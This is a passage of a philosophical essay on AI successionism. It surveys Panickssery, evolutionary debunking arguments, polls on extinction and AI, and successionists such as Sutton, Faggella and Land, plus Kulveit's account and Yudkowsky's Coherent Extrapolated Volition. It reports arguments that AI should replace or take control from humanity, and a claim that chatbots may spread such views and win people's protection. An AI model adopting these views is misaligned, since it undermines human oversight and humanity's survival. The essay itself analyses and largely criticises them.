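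He expects it to conflict with impartial reasons eventually. He assumes it is better for a population with very good lives to exist than not, and better for a population with wretched lives not to exist. The longer humanity lasts, the more likely it is to reach a time when further generations would be wretched. The people alive then might have an impartial duty to let the species end, but also a strong reason of their own to keep it going. Artificial heirs could make that choice less painful by carrying on some of the last generation's work. This is a reason to have heirs ready for a time when human lives can no longer go well, but not to bring that time forward.

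### A preference for one's own kind

In *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, Nina Panickssery defends attachment to humanity as a preference for her own kind, like her preference for her relatives over strangers with similar traits. She grants that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, but says that critics who ask her for one have missed the point, because her preference doesn't rest on a theory of value. She objects that successionists deny this preference altogether.

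She tests it on some unusual cases. She is comfortable with chimpanzee-like ancestors evolving into humans, and contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees farm llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees, and take over the planet. She then imagines entering a computer simulation with her family, where their descendants live and evolve very quickly before coming out to repopulate the world. She thinks this might be acceptable if the simulation were free of errors and the lives inside it were as real as ours. She insists that every generation would have to live fully, because she values her children whether or not they have children of their own. She is less sure about editing her own genes, one at a time, until she became her own remote descendant, but she might agree if she could reflect on each step and endorse it.

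Panickssery has considered cases that might have undermined her attachment to this line of parents and children, and has adjusted it to fit them, so the attachment isn't just a reflex. An artificial mind that a company built from scratch would not belong to the line, however kind it was.

Her weakest argument is that biology has hardwired the preference into her. People also seem to have an inborn urge to hurt those who oppose them, and many work hard to suppress it. She could reply that this urge gets in the way of things people care about more, whereas love of one's own kind usually doesn't. That is true for most people now, but someone who also wanted as much joy and as many kinds of mind as possible might find that a world reserved for humans left too little room for them. That person would have to decide which aim to give up, and the fact that one of them was inborn wouldn't settle the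 choice.

### What evolution explains

A defender of replacement could try to settle the question by arguing that this origin undermines the attachment. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument, and it goes roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection gave people a tendency to favour their own kind, because ancestors who had it left more descendants.
2. It would have done this whether or not humans really mattered more than other beings.
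3. The fact that humans seem to us to matter more is therefore no evidence that they do.
4. Without other evidence, a reflective person should stop giving them extra weight.

The argument is that we would feel humanity was important whether or not it was, so the feeling gives us no reason to think it is. Humanity might still be important.

Natural selection may not have produced attachment to humanity as a whole. It can easily explain why people favour their children and allies, but it is harder to see how it would produce loyalty to all eight billion humans, since people's most dangerous rivals have usually been other people. Humans probably began with loyalty to a family or band and extended it through reflection and imagination, as they extended sympathy from their own children to strangers and animals.

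The third step also doesn't affect everyone. Panickssery doesn't claim that humans really matter more, so she has no such belief to lose. A mother who learns why evolution made her love her son has not learned that she should love him less. Frick and Cohen are more vulnerable to this step, because they think that humanity or other existing things deserve a certain response from anyone who understands their value.

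But the defender of replacement also makes claims of that kind, since she thinks that the successors' happiness would be good and gives us a reason to create them. Natural selection can explain her attitude in the same way. Animals that minded injury survived more often, parents who minded their children's pain raised more of them, and people who felt sympathy for their allies received help in return. All this would have happened whether or not suffering was really bad and happiness really good. If the argument removes the extra weight that Frick gives to humanity, it should also remove the weight that the defender of replacement gives to well-being.

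She could answer that we don't have to rely on evolved intuitions to know that pain is bad, because we can feel it. Someone with a burned hand seems to know this directly, and nobody has a similar experience of humanity's final value. This is probably the best way to separate the two attitudes. But the experience shows at most that my pain is bad for me while I have it. To justify replacement, she also has to show that a stranger's pain matters as much as mine, that pleasure is good enough to be worth producing, and that it is worth creating new beings to have it. Feeling pain gives no evidence for that last claim, because nobody has experienced missing out on existence.

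She might say instead that evolution would not have given us equal concern for everyone. Ancestors who cared as much about strangers as about their own children would have left fewer descendants, so impartial concern must come from somewhere else, perhaps from reason. But an attitude that doesn't help us reproduce can still be a by-product of something that does. People enjoy crosswords, for example, although solving them doesn't help anyone raise children. Impartial concern may be ordinary sympathy plus a habit of looking for consistent rules. If so, the sympathy still comes from evolution, and applying it more widely doesn't make it better evidence.

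If selection favoured only narrower loyalties, loyalty to the whole species would pass the same test. The defender of replacement therefore can't use evolution to discredit Ben's attachment to humanity without also discrediting Anna's impartial concern for well-being. Someone who rejected both on evolutionary grounds would have no reason to prefer a world of successors to a human one, or either to an empty world.

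## What people say they want, and who favours succession

If evolution doesn't settle the choice between Ben and Anna, it matters how many real people resemble each. Psychologists and pollsters have some evidence about people's goals.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Most people surveyed say human extinction would be bad. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) asked 183 Americans whether it would be bad or not bad, and 78 per cent said bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked about extinction within the next hundred years and allowed a neutral answer. In two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, 69 and 66 per cent said it would be bad, and about 7 per cent said it would be good. Among 143 Chinese participants, 70 per cent said bad and 9 per cent said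 good.

These answers don't show that people object to humanity's absence as well as to the deaths. Most participants imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone painfully, which almost any moral theory would condemn. But they also tended to call extinction bad whether or not it involved suffering. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who died. An equivalence theorist would accept only the last. Successors might preserve human progress, and whether they would satisfy the duty to future generations depends on whether they count as a future generation.

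Schubert and his co-authors also tested Parfit's comparison between a catastrophe that kills most people and one that kills everyone. They lowered the deaths in the smaller catastrophe from 99 to 80 per cent so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the first two or the last two differed more. Parfit thought the last two differed far more.

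Some participants read a different version. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth said that survivors would have "a future which is better than today in every conceivable way". The table shows the percentage who agreed with Parfit that the second difference was greater.

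| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | not tested |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | not tested |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American one 855 and the student one 196. In the basic version, most people apparently thought about the victims, and judged by the number of victims, killing 80 per cent is nearly as bad as killing everyone. The sterility version is closest to the peaceful ending that Shiller describes, although it is still involuntary. It doubled agreement with Parfit in Britain, but the smaller rise in America was not statistically significant.

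The last row suggests that people object to extinction more strongly when it would prevent a better future. This resembles the view of Anna, who might say that a very good future without humans would be worth having too. But the people in this happy future were human. Participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the basic version didn't mention, so some may have reacted to that. To find out whether they cared about happiness or about happy humans, a researcher could add a version in which everyone dies and artificial beings enjoy the same wonderful future. If most people then stopped agreeing with Parfit, their concern would be largely impersonal.

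The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in some other order, including about a third of the Oxford students who read the basic version. Some of them may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in the ruins, but they never reached the second question.

### Whether people value new happy lives

Anyone who wants to create successors because they would be happy must think that new happy lives make the world better. Schubert and colleagues asked their first American sample whether they do, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not better") to 7 ("definitely better"). The average answer was 4.45, close to the midpoint. Answers varied widely, so the average may reflect disagreement between two groups more than a general lack of opinion. People who thought new happy lives improved the world were somewhat more likely to think extinction was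 bad.

Caviola and other colleagues studied the matter more thoroughly in nine experiments, reported in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022). Participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, so they didn't accept the procreation asymmetry. They considered a population good overall only if happy people outnumbered unhappy ones. They preferred both higher total happiness and higher average happiness, and the preference for a higher average led some to approve of adding miserable people to an even more miserable world. Prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for a higher total.

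On this evidence, ordinary people seem to accept some of the premises that the case for replacement needs. They give some weight to new happiness, although they would probably insist that successors suffer very little. The evidence doesn't show how much weight they would give to human survival.

### What surveys about AI have measured

Nobody seems to have asked the public or AI researchers whether they would want humanity to be replaced by better beings. The surveys from 2025 and 2026 cover only related questions.

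The polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) asked Americans whether AI that became more intelligent than humans would be "mostly beneficial or mostly harmful to people". Seventeen per cent said beneficial and 69 per cent said harmful. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accuses the firm of giving prominence to a science-fiction hypothetical while burying a nearly even split between optimists and pessimists about AI. The hypothetical is the relevant part here, but its wording covers only effects on people. A person who would welcome successors could still answer "harmful", because she might expect them to be bad for people and good overall.

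The firm later asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies present as successes. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI. People who won't give artificial beings legal rights are unlikely to count their well-being equally, as Anna does. But many of them may object only because they doubt that machines can feel anything, and better information could change that belief.

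Younger Americans can give quite different answers. In a poll for the Heartland Institute, an advocacy group, Rasmussen Reports (2025) asked whether people would support taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI control of most policy decisions, if AI kept improving. Forty-one per cent said yes and 49 per cent said no. Sharyl Attkisson's *41% of young voters say they'd give AI government power* (2025) reports that the sample was 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, and that 35 per cent would let an AI control the world's largest militaries "with the goal of reducing war casualties", wording that gives people a reason to say yes. A voter could also support government by machines because she expects them to look after humans well, so these answers don't show that voters want to be replaced.

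Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked for forecasts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes the best-known one, Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. In one version of the question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. These estimates don't show whether the researchers dreaded this outcome or looked forward to it.

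The question most closely related to values is in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the American public about machines that have experiences. Both groups rated statements on a scale centred on zero, with positive numbers meaning agreement.

| Statement | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never build such systems | −0.70 | 0.20 |
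| Developers should actively try to build them | 0.06 | −0.35 |
| They would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without experience | 0.29 | 0.76 |

The researchers were more open to creating conscious machines than the public was, though hardly enthusiastic. Someone willing to create such machines may still want humans to live alongside them, as Danaher does. Opposition is better evidence of a person's view on replacement, because someone who thinks nobody should ever build a conscious machine would have trouble favouring the artificial successor that most defenders of replacement have in mind.

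The following two estimates of how many people working on AI would accept replacement could be right, but neither is based on a count. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, puts the share of AI developers at 5 to 10 per cent but gives no source. In *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, Panickssery mentions in passing an impression that a large fraction of people working on AI safety would accept a good enough successor.

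Public arguments about AI and extinction don't help much with the count either, because they are seldom about whether extinction would be bad. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their views on cause and effect. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. Across all topics, the guests left 42 per cent of their value judgements unstated, a higher share than for any other kind of premise, presumably because they thought these were too obvious to mention.

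A survey of support for replacement would have to describe how well the successors lived and say that nobody was killed or forced to remain childless. It should also let people choose to have both a human world and a successor world. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, an essay against successionism, would love to see an engineered forest with easily climbed trees, glowing mushrooms, no ticks, and bears that never attack anyone, but wouldn't want it to replace all other forests. Many people may feel the same about successors, and a survey that made them pick one world wouldn't record that view.

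### What happens when people reflect

Even a perfect survey would measure only the goals people have now. To learn anything about idealised goals, researchers would want to know how people's answers change as they think harder.

Schubert and colleagues gave their participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In both the British and the American sample, people with higher scores were more likely to agree with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad. Reminding participants about long-term consequences also roughly doubled agreement. The researchers suggest that careful reflection might lead more people to Parfit's view. That is plausible, but people who do well on puzzles probably differ from others in education and other ways, and participants may have guessed from the reminder which answer the researchers expected. People who come to share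 Parfit's view could also still favour replacement, since someone who regrets the loss of future happiness may think that successors could supply it.

Coleman's group tried to change people's reasoning more directly. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk to a city of a million people. This made extinction look larger by comparison and lowered the median probability they required from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. But when they had to divide resources between preventing extinction and causes such as healthcare and education, they gave extinction no more priority than the other half did. In another experiment, some of the 568 participants received ten to fifteen minutes of training in how to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size,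 but this didn't change their priorities either.

People's priorities in these experiments didn't follow neatly from their stated beliefs, and they weren't very consistent to begin with. When one American sample was asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another American sample, which had to rank eight issues, placed it below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. An idealised person would have to remove this kind of conflict and, like the woman with the circular will, could do so in more than one way.

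The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers read pairs of moral dilemmas changed their verdicts about as much as it changed other people's. The dilemmas included the trolley problem, in which a person can save five people by causing the death of one. In a study published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effect. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these very problems, or that they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

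These studies fall far short of idealisation. The experiments gave people a paragraph to read, or at most fifteen minutes of instruction, on a subject many of them had probably never considered. The small effects they found don't rule out large ones over fifty years. The philosophers are a slightly better comparison, because they had spent years on similar questions. Their results support Sobel's worry that an ideal adviser's verdict might depend on which life she tried first.

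### Those who favour succession

A small number of people have thought about replacement for years and say they would welcome it. Some of them met in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences for an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor". According to Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella, the organiser, replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". If Faggella is right, successionists are a tiny minority in America, which would fit the polls, but Samuel thinks their subculture is growing in importance.

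Successionists, as she describes them, regard AI as our rightful heir and think it could become morally superior to us, so they consider it wrong to suppress AI or even to align it with human values. Their reasons differ, and some accept only part of this position.

Moravec, the roboticist who predicted that machines would supplant us, sees them as our descendants. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes him as being less alarmed than others because he considers future machines our "mind children", or "ourselves in more potent form". Truthdig's critical essay *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* adds his remark that our genes, after an arms race lasting four billion years, "have finally outsmarted themselves". For Moravec, the end of biological humanity isn't exactly a loss, since something of us continues in the machines. This reasoning wouldn't apply if the machines shared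 little with us beyond having been made by us.

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2025, also compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* article, quotes him asking whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents who would never want such a button would still expect the police to stop a grown son who tried to kill them. When the reporter asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was anything sacred about human DNA. Most people's objection to being wiped out has nothing to do with DNA, though this is a fair reply to someone who values the species for its biology.

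Truthdig also quotes Sutton as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we shouldn't resist it, even though the machines may displace us from existence. If succession is inevitable, that is a reason to prepare for it, as people prepare for old age, but not a reason to think it good. The same applies to Moravec's forecast.

Faggella's view is closer to Shiller's. He thinks that minds could exist that are as far above humans as humans are above rodents, and that it would be a poor ending for life on Earth if apes like us remained its highest form. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a remark that Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats, that moral value will not belong forever to creatures with opposable thumbs. Many opponents of succession could agree with that and add that humans matter too. Futurism objects that successionists treat humanity as an expendable stepping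 stone while assuming that intelligent, conscious beings have an important role in the universe. Faggella could answer that better minds matter more, though his comparison with rodents might make readers wonder how those minds would treat humans.

Accelerationists, who want technological change to go faster, are a more mixed group. The pseudonymous writer Beff Jezos, a leading voice of "effective accelerationism", appeals to thermodynamics. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, he claims that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy, and he wants his movement to help this process along. Even if the physics is correct, it would tell us which futures are likely, not whether we should help bring them about. A forest fire also turns useful energy into entropy very quickly, and we don't usually think we ought to help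 it. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto Kulveit also cites, writes that people have always been the masters of technology and always will be, which is nearly the opposite of handing over the world.

The British philosopher Nick Land, who developed his version of accelerationism in the 1990s, welcomes the end of humanity. Science and Culture Today's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), drawing on an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, explains that Land sees capitalism as a process leading to artificial superintelligence and human extinction. In Lê's account, Land takes joy in the thought that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future" because he is committed to an absolute, inhuman knowledge of reality rather than to anyone's welfare. Mind Matters (2026) quotes Lê's complaint that many of Land's current followers do not go this far and hope the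 upheaval will revive conservative human traditions.

Larry Page often appears on lists of successionists, but the evidence about him is indirect. His remark about digital life comes from a 2017 book by the physicist Max Tegmark, who recalled Page making it in an argument with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Newspapers have repeated Tegmark's account since. Musk, who took the human side in that argument, wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", meaning a species whose role is to start up a digital one. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers concluded Musk now wants machines to replace us, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. The post could be read that way, but one joking sentence is weak evidence, and a species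 could start up a digital one without being replaced by it.

Torres thinks the label "AI successionism" draws attention away from a larger group. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres distinguishes people who want to build separate machines that displace us from people who want to become posthuman themselves, by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds. The second group may dislike the first group's plan and still expect *Homo sapiens* to disappear. The distinction is useful, but some of Torres's examples are doubtful. Torres includes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, because he has said people will have to merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, because he has written that uploading might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should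 die out. Including the two men depends on Torres's prediction that posthumans would have no reason to keep ordinary humans around, and neither man has said he wants that outcome.

A related dispute is over whether humans will, or should, give up control to AI. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball says he thinks people in the AI industry commonly assume, usually without saying so, that companies that run without people will outcompete the others and humans will therefore lose their leading place in the world. In late 2026 the news site Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes Amodei's denial that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. Losing control is different from being replaced, since humanity could give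 up control and still live comfortably for millions of years. Someone might accept or expect that outcome and still be horrified by replacement.

### Why they agree

Successionists could take their agreement with one another as a sign that careful thought leads to their conclusion. Moravec, Sutton and Shiller come from different fields, and all three have thought about the question for longer than almost anyone who answers a poll. When several people independently reach the same answer, that is usually some reason to believe it.

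But their reasons don't fit together well. Moravec is reassured because the machines will resemble us, while Land is pleased because they won't. Jezos appeals to the direction the universe is already heading, and Shiller to what we owe to beings who might never exist unless we choose to create them. Their agreement strengthens the case only if more than one of these arguments is sound. The agreement at the symposium is even weaker evidence, because Faggella chose whom to invite to a meeting about worthy successors.

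Others have also thought about extinction for a long time and come to care more about preventing it. Schubert and colleagues put their basic question to people who had made reducing the risk of extinction their most important cause, and 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking agreed with Parfit that extinction would be uniquely bad. This group is also self-selected, and not all of its members would object to successors. Still, it would be hard to justify relying on the convictions of one small group of enthusiasts while ignoring those of the other.

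Kulveit argues instead that successionism spreads because it makes people feel better. In this account, people dislike tension between their beliefs, so an idea that removes the tension spreads more easily, whether or not it is true. People who build AI feel several such tensions. Most know the arguments that AI could be disastrous and are speeding it up anyway, yet they want to think of themselves as good. Becoming obsolete is a sad prospect even if nothing goes wrong, and extinction is dreadful to think about. Nobody likes to be on the losing side of history, and people have learned from the last few centuries that new technology generally makes life better.

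Believing that the builders are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good would relieve all of this at once. Kulveit thinks such beliefs emerge without a designer, because people recombine existing ideas and pass on the most soothing versions. Successionism can draw on disgust at human cruelty, the successful campaigns against racism, the thought that AIs are our children, and a belief in inevitable progress. Kulveit adds that AI systems may now help to spread it, since chatbots that claim to be conscious or speak of cosmic partnership tend to win people's attention and protection. Samuel also sees older influences. According to the notes for her interview on The Gray Area, a Vox podcast, the vision borrows from religious ideas about salvation and transcendence.

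This explanation fits some successionists better than others. Sutton has spent his career building learning machines, and believing that they are our rightful heirs would make that career look noble. But Moravec was writing in the 1980s, when robots could barely cross a room and few people in the field had much reason to feel guilty. Land and Shiller are philosophers who don't build AI. Kulveit could reply that such people supplied the ideas and that discomfort explains why those ideas are catching on now. Kulveit also grants that successionism is one of the less common ways to relieve the tension. A builder can instead tell herself that the risk is low, or that it is better for careful people to build advanced AI first, and then she doesn't need to want humanity to end.

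Kulveit says the essay isn't about whether successionism is true, although it calls the idea false and dangerous and lists some objections in an appendix. One is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, and then act as if they had shown that the kinds we're likely to get would be good. The strength of that objection doesn't depend on successionists' emotions. Kulveit's account of how the idea spreads can't show that it is false, because a comforting belief can be true. For example, a woman may believe that her plane will land safely because she couldn't bear to think otherwise, and she is very probably right. If Kulveit is right that some people in the AI industry believe in succession for a similar reason, we should give little weight to the fact that they believe it and look at their arguments instead.

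A commenter on the essay points out that someone could write almost the same one about AI safety, and calls it bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them. The commenter has a point, because the belief that AI threatens everyone also lets the people who hold it see themselves as heroes, and gives them a community and an urgent purpose. Ordinary opponents of succession may be motivated by fear for their jobs or their children, or by dislike of the idea that anything could be better than they are. Kulveit accepts part of this criticism and admits to similar worries about the spread of beliefs in AI doom.

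Kulveit expects the tension to be greatest among people closest to advanced AI, and to grow as the technology approaches. If so, researchers at the leading AI companies should accept replacement more often than equally well-informed researchers elsewhere, and some should change their minds after leaving. A survey could roughly test this account by checking both predictions, but it would need to ask people whether they want to be replaced.

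## From one person's idealised goals to humanity's

Suppose a perfect survey found that 30 per cent of people would favour replacement after careful reflection and 70 per cent would oppose it. Someone would still have to decide what humanity as a whole wanted. The majority might win, stronger feelings might count for more, or each group might get part of what it wanted.

### Why reflection may drive people apart

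Nobody would need to combine different answers if reflection led everyone to the same one. People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disagreements are about facts. But *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives reasons to think this agreement won't last. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different goals can agree on them. Anna and Ben, for example, would both pay for a malaria vaccine and try to prevent a nuclear war. Once they had finished tasks like these, only Anna would want to start creating successors.

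Some of today's agreement also comes from social pressure. In 1890, after the American government pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Someone who would welcome successors may likewise keep quiet because her friends would be appalled, and may eventually agree with them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. If each takes random steps across a plane, their average distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time, and their average distance from each other is about 1.4 times as large. So if a year of reflection moved each person one unit on average, a century would move each ten units and leave them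 about fourteen apart. This assumes that their steps are independent, but strong arguments could move everyone in the same direction. Whether rational agents would converge in this way is an old dispute.

Reflection also involves choices that facts and logic don't settle, such as how much to trust an intuition that conflicts with a simple theory. Two people who became utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what size of brain produces them most efficiently. A small difference can reverse a person's view of replacement. Ben's preference for the human world depended on giving human well-being more than four times the weight. Two people who gave it 3.9 and 4.1 times the weight would agree about nearly everything but prefer different worlds.

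Many people might also refuse to accept what their idealised selves decided. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that you would change your plans. A person could likewise keep her attachment to humanity even if she suspected that her idealised self would lose it. If she refused to accept that self's decision, it would be odd to call the decision her own, though her refusal wouldn't show that it was wrong.

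### What the formula asks

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky proposes an AI that would act only where people's idealised wishes fit together. He doesn't assume that everyone will agree. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, roughly what he would choose under better conditions, is to take box B. Yudkowsky's formula describes four improvements that lead from people's decisions to their volitions.

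The phrase "knew more" covers Fred's case. A woman who opposes successors only because she thinks machines can't feel is in Fred's position if some machines can.

"Thought faster" also covers thinking longer and more cleverly. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, he would find an elegant way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. With more thought, someone torn between a human world and a world of successors might also find a third arrangement that gave her most of what she liked about both.

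"Were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. He says it's because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and if he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The same idealisation could weaken someone's attachment to humanity if they are ashamed of being tribal, or strengthen it if they wish they were more loyal to their fellow humans.

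"Had grown up farther together" means that the AI would estimate how people would influence each other over years of living and arguing together. Yudkowsky hopes this would include the social forces that make people kinder. Talking to each other might also keep their views from drifting as far apart as they would if each person reflected alone.

The rest of the formula gives people some control over the process. Before the AI works out Fred's volition, it works out which of his desires he would want it to take into account. Ben could insist on keeping his attachment to humans, while someone who considered her own attachment a prejudice could leave it out. The AI should also keep options open where humanity's wishes depend on decisions that people haven't made yet. The procedure can replace itself if people turn out to want that.

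### Spread, muddle and distance

Some idealised wishes are a poor guide to action. Yudkowsky uses three measures to describe what can be wrong with such wishes, though he calls them ad hoc and expects to find better ones.

| Measure | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the idealised wish is | A woman has a 30 per cent chance of ending up in favour of replacement, depending on how her reflection happens to go |
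| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | A man would complain if successors replaced humanity and also complain if they didn't |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to the person today | A woman would favour replacement only after changes that made her reasons incomprehensible to her present self |

At a short distance, a person would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education and a lot of argument before the wish seemed obvious to her. At a long distance, she would not understand it.

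Wishes cohere when many people strongly share them, with little spread or muddle, and nobody strongly opposes them. This differs from a majority vote. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He gives no formula, but if 60 people in a group of 100 each pushed with a strength of 1, and 10 people each pushed the other way with a strength of 7, the smaller group would win by 70 to 60.

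Yudkowsky expects some wishes to cohere better than others. Hatreds tend to cancel out, because Indians who hate Pakistan want the opposite of what Pakistanis who hate India want. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. Attachment to humanity should also add up, since the survival of the species would satisfy everyone who wants it, and so should concern for the happiness of successors. These two wishes conflict only when humans and successors need the same resources, so a procedure based on coherence might find a lot of support for having both.

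### More power to forbid than to command

In the first version of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, muddle, spread and distance weaken a command much faster than they weaken a prohibition. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That might not be a good reason to make people today fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably is one to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

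Suppose that idealised humanity would want to give way to successors, but only after changes so great that nobody alive could follow its reasons. Under the rule, that wish would not be enough, because it would be a command to bring about one particular outcome. A wish for an empty world would fail for the same reason. But an equally incomprehensible horror at replacement might be enough to prevent it.

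A defender of replacement could try to rephrase her wish as a prohibition on letting humanity continue. But the rule also requires more agreement for a prohibition that excludes a wider range of futures, and hers would exclude every future with humans in it. A general ban on replacement would also exclude a wide range, so it would need more agreement than a ban on one kind of successor. If successors already existed, the rule would help protect them from destruction too.

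When people's wishes are too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. "Humanity doesn't want anything in particular" is a possible answer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account, applies the same idea issue by issue. If people agree that they don't want to become paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the pizza alone. With replacement, however, leaving the issue alone favours one side, because humanity will presumably carry on as long as the AI does nothing.

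### What happened to the rule

Yudkowsky changed his mind about this rule before he finished the paper. He realised that he had confused a starting procedure for finding out what people want with a pleasant world for them to live in afterwards, and he now thought the rule belonged mainly to the second. The starting procedure might still include it, but not if it made the procedure too hard to improve.

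He worried that the programmers' first attempt would have faults that people could correct only with unrealistic levels of agreement. A rule that requires compromise is especially hard to remove, because people would have to compromise about how to remove it. He therefore wanted people to be able to rewrite the starting procedure completely if they agreed strongly enough.

This greatly weakens the protection against replacement. If enough idealised people agreed, they could write a new procedure without the rule, and that procedure could act on a wish that nobody alive today would understand. They could also strengthen the protection. Yudkowsky guesses that the next procedure would contain a bill of rights, perhaps one that later generations could never repeal. But his guess is about what idealised people would want, so someone who doubts that they would want humanity to continue has no reason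 to rely on it.

*What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) briefly restates the idea, saying that the AI should write whatever new code has "the most coherent support" across the whole species. Read literally, this would let the proposal with the most support win even if many people opposed it. But the post lists positions without arguing for them, so it may not be safe to read much into the wording.

In the comments, Robin Hanson objects that Yudkowsky's choice of method is still his own preference, and that many people would see an AI built to carry it out as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky replies that someone who divides a pie into three shares isn't on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie, even if both are doing what they want. That is a good reply to the charge of selfishness, but it doesn't show that everyone would accept his method.

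### An 80 per cent majority

Yudkowsky also worries that a majority might use the procedure to do something terrible. Suppose only 20 per cent of people are nice, even after idealisation. The other 80 per cent might support a rule that lets anyone with a computer do anything with it, even create innocent minds and torture them. Among voters, the rule would hurt only those who care about fairness, so it would pass. The majority might also rewrite the procedure to leave out the 20 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility.

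The victims have no vote because the starting procedure counts only people alive now. Under the same procedure, humans would decide whether to create successors, and the successors would have no say. A commenter on the Arbital page lists several other ways to assign votes, such as giving them to every human who has ever lived, to people in proportion to their present influence, or to those who would have existed in future generations. If possible successors also had votes, they might easily outnumber us and vote themselves into existence.

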